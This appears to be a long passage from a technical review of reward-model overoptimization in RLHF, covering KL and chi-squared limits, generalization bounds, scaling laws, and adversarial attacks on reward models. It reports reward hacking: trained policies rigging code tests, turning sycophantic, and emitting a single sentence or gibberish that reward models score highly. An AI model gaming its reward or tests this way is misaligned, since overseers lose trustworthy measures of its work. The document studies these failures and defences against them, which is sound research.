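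Even a well-tuned best-of-N gets worse if N grows too large. Sriraman and Block fix this by drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M, which is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, the method picks at random from the top 100 answers. In the one-in-1,000 example, about 10 of those would be worthless, so it would fail about 10% of the time, whereas best-of-10,000 would almost always fail. They also prove that inference-time pessimism can do far worse than this method when win rate is the goal.

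Win rate is a sensible standard for judging summaries or chat replies, where the numerical size of a difference means little. It is a poor standard for a developer worried about rare disasters, because a catastrophic answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss.

### Why a KL budget is weaker

Developers usually limit the KL divergence in reinforcement learning, which is the average of the natural logarithm of p(y)/p₀(y) over the policy's answers. The coverage coefficient is the average of the ratio itself. (The coverage coefficient minus one is the chi-squared divergence, though some authors halve it.) Each time the policy gives an answer that has become a million times as likely, that answer counts as a million in the coverage coefficient's average but only 13.8 in the KL divergence's.

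Suppose a policy behaves like the base policy 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives one particular answer that the base policy gives once in a million draws. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.08 nats, less than that of best-of-2, but its coverage coefficient is 101, about the same as that of best-of-200.

How much damage could a policy do within each kind of limit? If a share δ of the base policy's answers are worthless, a KL budget of K allows any share s up to the point where

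s log(s/δ) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − δ)) = K

The table gives the largest share of worthless answers for any policy that stays within the values that best-of-100 has.

| Limit | One in 1,000 worthless | One in 100,000 worthless |
|---|---|---|
| No answer more than 100 times as likely | 10% | 0.1% |
| Coverage coefficient of at most 50 | 22% | 2.2% |
| KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats | 62% | 37% |

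If errors become a hundred times rarer, the possible damage falls by a factor of 100 under the cap, by a factor of 10 under the coverage limit, and by only about 40% under the KL budget. A very low measured error rate is therefore much less reassuring when a KL budget is the only limit on optimization.

If errors can be arbitrarily large, a KL budget may give no protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have a heavy tail under the base policy, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by giving extreme answers very rarely. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, and a policy produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers. Its average score rises by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in one answer in 100,000, the score rises at least as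 much, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The policy matches the base policy almost all the time, so true reward hardly improves. The coverage coefficient, however, is about 100,000 in the first case and about 100 million in the second. The mean squared error in this example is 3, so by Cauchy–Schwarz no policy can reach an average error of 10 without a coverage coefficient of at least 33.

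Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found the tails mostly consistent with a light-tailed distribution. The highest-scoring text found by a deliberate search was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add only a few hundredths of a point. The limitless version of the problem also can't occur when the score has an upper limit, as it does for any model that accepts inputs of limited length. That version therefore probably doesn't affect today's reward models. The weakness in the table above remains, because it arises even when no error is larger than 1.

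*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two penalties when scores have a range R. The best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also build an example in which every choice of β for a KL penalty either lets the policy exploit errors or holds it back too much, while the chi-squared version can avoid both. Their training method changes only one line of DPO.

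### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that is easier to relate to a test result. They start from the correlation r between score and true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × (C − 1))) / r

For a single prompt with Gaussian scores and a correlation of 0.9 between score and true reward, best-of-10 raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations and has a C of 5.3, so true reward rises by at least 0.71 of its own standard deviations. This is close to the largest gain the formula can guarantee. By N = 60 it guarantees no gain, because the penalty exceeds the increase in score. If true reward and error were both Gaussian and independent, the real gain would keep growing with N, so the formula is cautious, but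 it makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

They then trained a language model against a small reward model, with a larger one supplying the true reward. The results are medians of five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

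Either penalty prevents the disaster. Their results differ by only 0.13, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this experiment is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better results. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Training may rarely find the policies that make a KL budget so weak in theory.

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting how far a policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches, not just in its individual choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy whose score included the cost of insulin learned to give slightly less insulin at each step. Each choice stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

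### Scaling laws for overoptimization

Bounds describe what could happen. Scaling laws describe what usually does. Gao and colleagues fitted the first well-known ones in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and smaller ones, trained on its verdicts, as the targets. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

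reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-N, the formula puts the peak at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain lasts until about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had later and higher peaks. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty was no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

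These formulas are useful for planning, but fitting a and b requires the gold score, and a developer who has the gold score could simply watch for its peak. Gao and colleagues also found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of training data, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule for data. They prove that with a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

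σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument has two halves. A policy that moves K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about reward can gain at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The expected best of n Gaussian draws grows like √(2 log n).

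For example, let M = 100,000 and p = 0.01. The logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9σ, even with a KL budget above 7.6 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 4.5σ. With a budget of 3 nats, the limit is 2.4σ in both cases, and more data wouldn't change it.

The formula comes from a very simple model in which every answer's true reward is an independent Gaussian draw. Learning about one answer therefore reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas real reward models depend on that kind of generalization. The model also assumes that the choice of pairs to compare doesn't depend on the answers' quality. Nobody can measure p directly, and with p = 0.0001 the ceiling in the example would drop to 2.5σ. A reward model may also fall well short of the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues show that some reward model comes within a constant factor of it, but theirs gives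 each answer its expected true reward given all the data. Optimizing against such a model never lowers true reward on average, a property that ordinary reward models don't have.

In experiments, they trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted this model very slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments clearly show that returns to data diminish steeply, but they give weaker evidence for the exact formula. They used no human labels and no reinforcement learning, only selection and reweighting of stored answers.

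### What developers would have to know

All the bounds on error and regret require the reward model's error against the true reward, measured on the base policy's own answers. Developers usually don't have this measurement, because their labels are noisy and sometimes biased, and their benchmarks consist largely of answers from other language models. If the base policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 draws and the benchmark doesn't contain it, multiplying the benchmark error by N doesn't account for it. The squared-error bound also needs errors measured in points on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide. Several of the regret bounds contain unspecified constants, so they show how regret grows but can't certify a numerical limit.

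The developer sets the coverage for best-of-N and quantilizers, so it is easy to know. For reinforcement learning, the developer has to estimate it from the policy's own answers, and rare answers with huge ratios can dominate the average. The policy above gives a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, so a sample of 100 outputs would miss that answer 37% of the time. When that happens, the estimated coverage coefficient would be about 1 instead of 101.

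A developer could enforce a cap after training by comparing each output's probability under the two policies and, when the ratio is above B, sometimes replacing the output with a fresh draw from the base policy. But in a language model, the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words. If training makes each word of a 500-word answer just 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely. A cap of 100 would replace nearly all such answers and undo most of what the training achieved.

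By the same arithmetic, the bounds are nearly useless for reinforcement learning at its usual strength. The coverage coefficient is always at least exp(KL), which is about 22,000 at the 10 nats that OpenAI typically reached before true quality began to fall. For the squared-error bound to guarantee that fewer than 10% of the optimized policy's answers are worthless, fewer than about one in 2.2 million of the base policy's answers can be worthless. Confirming this by random sampling would take at least 6.6 million human judgements, with no worthless answers found.

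## Can generalization bounds cover the optimized policy?

Finding very rare errors by random sampling takes millions of human judgements. But developers already have many labelled comparisons, because they trained the reward model on them. A generalization bound is a way to get a guarantee out of training data:

expected loss on new data ≤ training loss + complexity term

The new data must come from the same distribution as the training data. The complexity term is there because training searches a huge number of possible reward models for one that fits the data, and the more there are, the easier it is to find one that fits by chance.

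The simplest complexity term comes from counting. If k bits are enough to specify any reward model that training could produce, there are at most 2^k candidates. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's error rate on new pairs exceeds its error rate on the training pairs by more than

√((k log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

where n is the number of independent training pairs. A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters has k = 16 billion. With 100,000 pairs, the complexity term is then about 235, or 23,500 percentage points. Theorists call a bound like this vacuous, because it allows every possible error rate. To get the term down to 10 points with the same data, k would have to be about 2,900 bits, or 360 bytes.

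### Bounds for reward models trained on comparisons

Counting is crude, because many different parameter settings produce nearly the same scores. Uniform-convergence bounds use finer measures of complexity, but still limit the gap between training loss and expected loss for every reward model in a class at once. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove one for plain, fully connected networks trained on comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

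c × κ × √(|A| × D × p × L × log(1/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of comparisons, p the number of parameters, D the number of layers and |A| the number of possible answers to a prompt. κ is the largest penalty that any model in the class can receive on one comparison, L is a logarithmic factor that depends mainly on the network's width, and c is an unspecified constant.

If p is a billion, D is 30, N is 100,000 and each prompt has only two possible answers, the bound is about 775 even with the other factors set to 1. By comparison, a reward model that gives every answer the same score has an average penalty of 0.69.

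PAC-Bayes bounds don't treat all candidates alike. The theorist fixes a probability distribution over models, called the prior, before seeing the data, and the complexity term depends on how far training moves away from it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, apply the idea to a reward model that scores answers in two steps. It draws random weights for objectives such as safety and random features for each answer, then computes the score from these. With probability at least 1 − δ,

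expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + log(1/δ) + 2.5 log N + 8) / (2N − 1))

where "error" is the share of pairs ranked wrongly. KL measures how far the distributions of the weights and features lie from their priors, added up over all N training pairs.

Because KL is a sum over the training pairs, it grows as N grows. This bound can never guarantee an error rate below 1/2. Let k be the average KL per pair. The square-root term in the bound is then at least √(k/2). Under the prior, both answers' features come from the same distribution, so the model would be wrong at least half the time. Pinsker's inequality implies that moving k nats from the prior changes that error rate by at most √(k/2). The training error is therefore at least 1/2 − √(k/2), and the two terms of the bound add up to at least 1/2.

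N must also be the number of independent observations. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies data with several rated answers per prompt. In its bound for a finite class trained on differences between ratings, part of the squared error shrinks with the total number of answers, but another part shrinks only with the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 100 answers to each, this second part is of order 1/1,000 rather than 1/100,000.

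### A useful bound for a policy

None of the reward-model bounds in this section gives a useful number for a large reward model, though a better bound may exist elsewhere. There is a useful bound for a related problem, reinforcement learning with exact checkers for the reward. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model this way on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their guaranteed accuracy on new prompts is 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and only 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy.

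They achieved this by making the result of training extremely compressible. They first trained a strong model normally, then taught a copy of the original model to imitate it while changing very few numbers, and finally rounded those numbers to five levels. The complexity term depends only on the final, compressed change, so the search that found it doesn't add to the term. In three of the four areas, the penalty for generalizing to new prompts was 7 to 8 points, which by their formula corresponds to a change of less than a kilobyte. They also had at least 400,000 training prompts in each area.

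This bound does cover the optimized policy. It concerns the accuracy of the policy's own answers, and it holds for every policy in the class, however the developer found it. This works because an exact checker correctly judges any answer a policy produces, which leaves only the prompts to generalize over.

The theorem also holds if a fixed reward model replaces the checker, as long as its scores are bounded. But it then guarantees only the policy's average score on new prompts. An overoptimized policy could have a high guaranteed average score and still give very poor answers.

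A similar compression trick might give a useful bound for a large reward model. But that bound would certify the same quantity as a held-out test, which needs only a few thousand pairs and works for a model of any size.

### All reward models, but one distribution

Generalization bounds for reward models hold for every reward model in a class, but only for one distribution of answers. To cover the optimized policy, a bound must hold for one reward model and every policy the optimizer might choose.

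Without a limit on the policies, such a bound is the same thing as a bound on the worst-case error. Write e(y) for the size of the reward model's error on answer y, and suppose that the average error is at most b under every policy. The proof takes two lines:

- For any answer y, some policy always gives y. Its average error is e(y), so e(y) ≤ b.
- Conversely, if e(y) ≤ b for every answer, the average under any policy is also at most b.

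If policies can raise the probability of any answer only by a limited factor, their largest possible average error lies between the average case and the worst case. When no answer can become more than B times as likely as under the base policy, this maximum is the average error over the worst 1/B, by probability, of the base policy's answers. In the opening five-answer example, it is 0.27 for B = 1, 1.07 for B = 10, and 8.0 for B = 100 or more.

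A bound on average error is easy to mistake for a bound on the error of every output. In *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyse process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and learn from right-or-wrong labels. They first prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the gap between average loss on new data and training loss, then use the same quantity to limit the error for every candidate solution in a best-of-N search.

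The average bound doesn't justify that step. A reward model with an average error of 0.01 could be wrong by the full range on one solution in 100. A search over 256 candidates, the largest number they tried, would then have a 92% chance of including at least one such error. Their second theorem is valid if the error is small on every candidate, but that assumption rules out the errors that best-of-N would select.

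### Adding a term for the shift

One approach is to include in the bound how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider a developer who uses n prompts, with K answers each, to estimate a policy's objective, which is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Scores and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many implementations clip each answer's log ratio (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy) to between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme answers can't destabilize training.

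With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true objective, which uses the true reward and no clipping, by at most the sum of three terms:

- sampling: (1 + 2βτ) × (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)))
- reward shift: √(C × mean squared error)
- clipping: β × average of max(0, |log ratio| − τ)

The sampling term accounts for random variation in the sample. It is 0.044 with 10,000 prompts, four answers per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence. The clipping term is zero if no log ratio exceeds τ, and 0.01 if 5% of answers have a log ratio of 14.

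The reward-shift term is the squared-error bound from the previous section. The mean squared error is the reward model's error on its training distribution, and C is the coverage coefficient of the policy relative to that distribution. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01, so a typical error is 0.1. Since C is at least exp(KL), the term is at least 0.16 at a KL of 1 nat, passes 1, the whole range of the reward, by about 4.6 nats, and is at least 14.8 at 10 nats.

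More prompts and answers shrink only the sampling term. The key assumption is that C is finite, and the bound is useful only if C is also small.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Instead of accepting the shift, a developer can try to correct for it. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning with importance weighting. Each old comparison gets a weight equal to

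(chosen answer's probability ratio) × (rejected answer's probability ratio)

where each ratio divides the answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the base policy. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy, without any new labels.

This matters most when no reward model in the class can match human judgement exactly. The model that best fits the base policy's answers is then generally not the one that best fits the current policy's answers, and more data from the base policy doesn't fix this.

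Their theorem compares the reweighted reward model with the best one in the class for the current policy. If no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess loss is at most

4W × (Rademacher complexity) + W × M × √(2 log(2/δ) / N)

The Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random noise on N pairs. The key assumption is the cap W. If each answer can become up to 100 times as likely, W can be 10,000, and offsetting that factor in the last term would take 100 million times as many comparisons.

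The weighted estimate can have high variance because a few comparisons with huge weights can dominate the total. A standard rule of thumb is that N weighted pairs are as informative as about N divided by the average squared weight unweighted pairs. When the two answers to a prompt are sampled independently, the average squared weight is the square of the coverage coefficient. Best-of-100 has a coverage coefficient of about 50, so the average squared weight is about 2,500, and 100,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 40 unweighted ones. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, they are equivalent to less than one.

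For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights heavily in their language-model experiments, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The theorem doesn't cover the flattened weights, but the method still did well. In summarization, a small language model trained this way produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, as judged by a stronger reward model, compared with 62.9% under ordinary training.

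Part of the improvement came from the method also measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6%. Changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, adding one reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to 71.7%. These runs are therefore weak evidence for the reweighting.

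### Assuming clear preferences

Other results make assumptions about the comparisons. Luo and colleagues use a margin condition, under which people clearly prefer the best answer to any other on most prompts. A parameter α between 0 and 1 describes how clear the preferences are, and 0 means no assumption at all. The regret of always choosing the highest-scoring answer is then at most a constant times

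(squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α))

If the squared error is 0.001 and we ignore the constant, the bound is 0.1 at α = 0, 0.03 at α = 0.5 and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences help because a small error in the scores can't change which answer comes first.

An average-case bound can hold even for a policy that always chooses the highest-scoring answer, which is the strongest possible optimization. The squared error here is averaged over prompts but summed over all possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

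To show that training makes this error small, Luo and colleagues rely mainly on a further assumption, that the comparisons link all the possible answers well enough. They measure this with a number computed from the graph of which answers were compared with each other. Their error bound divides by this number, which can't exceed 2/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, as in their experiments, the number is 2. With a million it is at most 0.000002, and a language model has far more possible answers than that.

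### Linking the comparisons to the policy's answers

Pukdee and colleagues replace this requirement with a more flexible one. Their "connectivity" depends on the comparisons, on the class of reward models and on a chosen evaluation distribution. Take two reward models from the class and compute

(average squared disagreement on the compared pairs) / (variance of their disagreement on the evaluation distribution)

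where a disagreement on a pair is the difference between the two models' score gaps. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two models in the class. It is low if two reward models can agree on nearly all the training comparisons but differ greatly on the answers that matter.

The evaluation distribution could be the distribution of the optimized policy's answers. Suppose a reward model is a weighted sum of length and politeness. Comparisons among short answers are enough to learn both weights, and so to score long answers that nobody has compared. A coverage coefficient can't account for this kind of generalization.

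The main version of the theorem avoids the extremal Goodhart problem by assuming that the true reward belongs to the class. In the example, this means that true reward must keep rising with length at the same rate, however long the answer gets. If people stop liking longer answers at some point, the scores can be badly wrong even when connectivity is high.

Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity for four public datasets, all tested on UltraFeedback, and found values from 0.000085 to 0.0015. UltraFeedback's own training data scored 0.0009. The bound on squared error divides by connectivity, so this value multiplies the bound by about 1,100. The bound's main terms shrink roughly like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so offsetting that factor would take about 1.2 million times as many comparisons. Yet the actual reward model reached 82% accuracy with 10,000 comparisons, so the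 bound is far too pessimistic here.

Connectivity may be more useful as a warning. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, although high connectivity didn't ensure good accuracy. A developer can calculate connectivity without new labels, so it could help identify when a policy has moved somewhere the old comparisons provide little information about.

### Reusing a test set

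A guarantee weakens when the policy changes. It also weakens when developers use test results to choose the reward model, training data, settings or stopping point.

Choosing among several candidates loosens the bound only a little if the developer fixes them all in advance. In the bound by Tang and colleagues, choosing among M fixed checkpoints of a policy adds at most log M to the logarithms in the sampling term. For M = 100, this makes the sampling term about 50% larger. Saving 100 checkpoints from a training run and picking the best is therefore fairly safe, as long as the test data played no part in training.

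Guarantees are much harder to give when each result influences the next candidate, because we have to count every candidate the developer might have built. If 100 successive tests each report accuracy to the nearest percentage point, there are about 101^99 possible candidates. The table gives the margins at 95% confidence for a test of 2,000 pairs, assuming the developer sees only the reported results.

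| How the developer uses the test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Tests one reward model | 3.0 points |
| Tests 100 reward models fixed in advance | 4.6 points |
| Tests 100 in succession, seeing only "pass" or "fail" | 13.5 points |
| Tests 100 in succession, seeing the accuracy in whole points | 34 points |

These are worst-case limits, and ordinary development probably does much less damage. But a developer who wants a certificate can avoid the problem by keeping a second test set and using it once, after making every decision.

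### Labelling the current policy's answers

The most direct response to a changed policy is to collect new labels on its answers. If the labelled answers are a fresh random sample, the ordinary guarantees apply again, whatever happened earlier in training. They need no coverage coefficient, because the sample is drawn from the policy being evaluated.

However, the guarantee covers only that policy. If the developer trains further, the new policy may favour answers that were rare in the sample. The developer can limit this by labelling new samples often. If 1% of the current policy's answers are badly overrated, and the next stage of training makes no answer more than twice as likely, then at most 2% of the next policy's answers are badly overrated. A new sample then replaces that bound with a fresh measurement. Without new samples, the bound doubles at each stage, so after 15 stages it has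 grown by a factor of about 33,000.

Moving 10 nats from the base policy takes at least 15 such stages. Suppose people judge 2,000 answers at the start of each stage and never find a badly overrated one. The developer can then say, with 95% confidence for all the stages together, that the share of badly overrated answers was below 0.29% at the start of every stage and below 0.58% throughout training. If the developer retrains the reward model, the bound requires new labels that test the new version and weren't used to train it.

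This takes 30,000 judgements, which would be about 15 years of full-time work for one person at an hour each, as for the professional work in *GDPval*, or about six months at two minutes each. Ackermann and colleagues avoided new labels because they are costly and slow to collect. Fifteen stages is also a minimum, because ordinary training doesn't keep the probabilities of whole answers within a factor of two between samples.

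A developer who only wants to certify the final policy can skip the intermediate samples and have people judge the final policy's answers after training. This doesn't involve the reward model. Repeated labelling is still useful because it can reveal a growing error before the policy has learned to rely on it. But an error that stayed at one in 100,000 answers would probably escape all 15 samples.

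## What does a search for adversarial examples establish?

An adversarial search looks for rare errors by optimizing an answer until the reward model scores it too highly. In this setting, an adversarial example is an answer that outscores a better one.

A single adversarial example puts a floor under the worst-case error. Suppose a bad answer outscores a good one by s points, while the good answer's true reward is higher by t points. The reward model's errors on the two answers then differ by s + t, so

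larger of the two errors ≥ (s + t) / 2

This holds wherever the zero of the scale is. Often nobody can quantify t, but it can't be negative if the good answer really is better, so half the score gap is a lower bound.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. On 100 test prompts, reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points. Nonsense made of repeated code fragments and scraps of several languages averaged 43.8, and all 800 nonsense answers outscored the references. The average gap was 26.3 points, so the model's score for at least one answer is off by 13 points or more. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that size implies a probability of about four in a trillion that the reference is preferred.

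A found failure gives no information about how often a policy will produce it.

### What a failed search shows

A failed search supports only a narrow certificate. If an attack fails on each of 128 randomly chosen prompts, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 2.3% of prompts from the same source. This bounds the success rate of one attack at one level of effort, but not the worst-case error.

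Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* how little such a certificate can mean. They trained a reward model on a gold model's verdicts and attacked it on 128 prompts. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its answer above the ordinary policy's average while the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below normal. Swapping words for synonyms and rewriting answers in another style never succeeded on the test prompts, despite dozens of attempts per prompt. Then they trained a language model to attack, and it succeeded on every test prompt with four attempts each. A developer who had tried only synonyms could have validly issued the 2.3% certificate.

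The figure of four attempts understates the effort, because training an attacker of this kind took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs. Effort also matters a great deal in simpler searches. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) chose 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which all their reward models preferred the right answer. They then edited the wrong answers step by step, keeping the edits that scored best. Each attack could score up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, or 131,072 in all. Crude edits, such as misspellings and swapped words, made an ordinary reward model prefer the wrong answer 93% of the time. This took 98 steps on average, counting failed attacks as 512. Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller search budgets can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

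### How an attacker differs from a policy

An attack predicts what will happen in training only to the extent that the attacker resembles the policy being trained. The attacker may write things that the policy practically never would, and it may also be restricted in ways the policy is not.

The gibberish attack is an example of extra reach. An ordinary language model wrote the answers, but a fixed substitution turned its words into nonsense before the reward model scored them. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model, using only the scores and no KL penalty. The search mattered, because none of 800 random strings beat a reference answer, and their average score was −3.4. In one version of the attack, cutting the answers from 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,792 lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7, well below the references.

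*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attacker that was too limited. The paper tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, at three levels of pressure.

The first level used fixed edits. Harmless rewording barely changed the scores, which is good, but some edits that should have mattered also had little effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, deleting the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and by 0.20 for a Skywork model.

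At the second level, a search with access to the models' internals looked for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. It raised the average score the smallest model gave to eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens also raised the scores of eight solutions from another exam. The search failed against the Qwen model, where the best 100 tokens it found lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44.

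The third level was ordinary reinforcement learning, with a small language model as the policy. The reward from the Qwen model reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to stop after writing one sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. This reward model is built to find mistakes, and the sentence contains no mathematical mistake.

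The model that resisted the attack failed completely in training. The attacker could only add tokens to a flawed solution, but the policy could leave the solution out. The search was probably also weak. In the first-level tests, padding a solution with extra words changed the Qwen model's score by only about 0.01, so a competent search should at least have found something harmless to insert.

The smallest Skywork model, which the token search had broken, also did badly when used to train a policy. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy's accuracy never exceeded 4%. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that share probably came from style. The policy could solve almost none of these competition problems before training, so there was little correct work for any reward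 model to reinforce, and a stronger policy might have done better.

### Testing for known failures

A developer can also skip the search and test for known failures. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built RewardHackBench from 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that has a planted flaw. About two thirds of the pairs are legal questions. Two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, a language model planted the flaws, and three law students checked the results. The answers in each legal pair are nearly the same length, so a preference for longer answers can't explain a reward model's mistakes on those pairs.

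The table gives the share of pairs on which eight public reward models preferred the good answer.

| Planted flaw | Worst model | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with authority, such as invented court cases | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Broken reasoning, such as a missing part of a legal test | 66% | 79% | 89% |
| Telling users what they want to hear, or misusing caveats | 63% | 77% | 86% |
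| Answering a different question | 47% | 67% | 92% |
| Polished writing that hides errors | 72% | 80% | 88% |

The category results hide worse failures on specific kinds of error. One model with 3 billion parameters always scored the good answer higher than one that put the burden of proof on the wrong party. But when the bad answer presented an uncertain conclusion as settled by dropping words like "likely", the same model scored the good answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs. Larger models were not always more accurate, since the largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 80% and one with 3 billion averaged 83%.

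These results measure held-out accuracy on an unusual distribution of pairs. A policy would adapt its answers to the particular reward model during training, but nobody did that for these pairs.

### Training on the failures

Once a search has found failures, the obvious next step is to train the reward model on them. Bukharin and colleagues call their version Adv-RM:

1. Take the target reward model and a second one. Train an adversarial policy to write answers that the target scores highly and the second scores very low.
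2. Keep an answer only if the target scores it above the ordinary policy's average and the two reward models disagree about it unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of these answers with an above-average answer from the ordinary policy, and label the ordinary answer as better.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

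As long as an answer clears the target's threshold, the adversarial policy's reward is

target's score − λ × second model's score

where λ is about 10. The large λ pushes the policy towards answers that the second model considers terrible. With equal weights, the attack's success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%.

The method needs no new human labels because it treats strong disagreement as a sign of a bad answer. This works only for extreme cases. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among the ordinary policy's answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversarial policy's answers.

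After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the experiment with a gold model, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and more gradually. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary test would barely have shown the change. The procedure took three times as much compute as standard training. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

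The method can't find an error that both reward models share. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by training policies on tasks with well-known exploits. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means rigging the tests or writing code that just returns the expected outputs.

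| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
| No protection | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 261 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 |
| Reward model retrained on a new attacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

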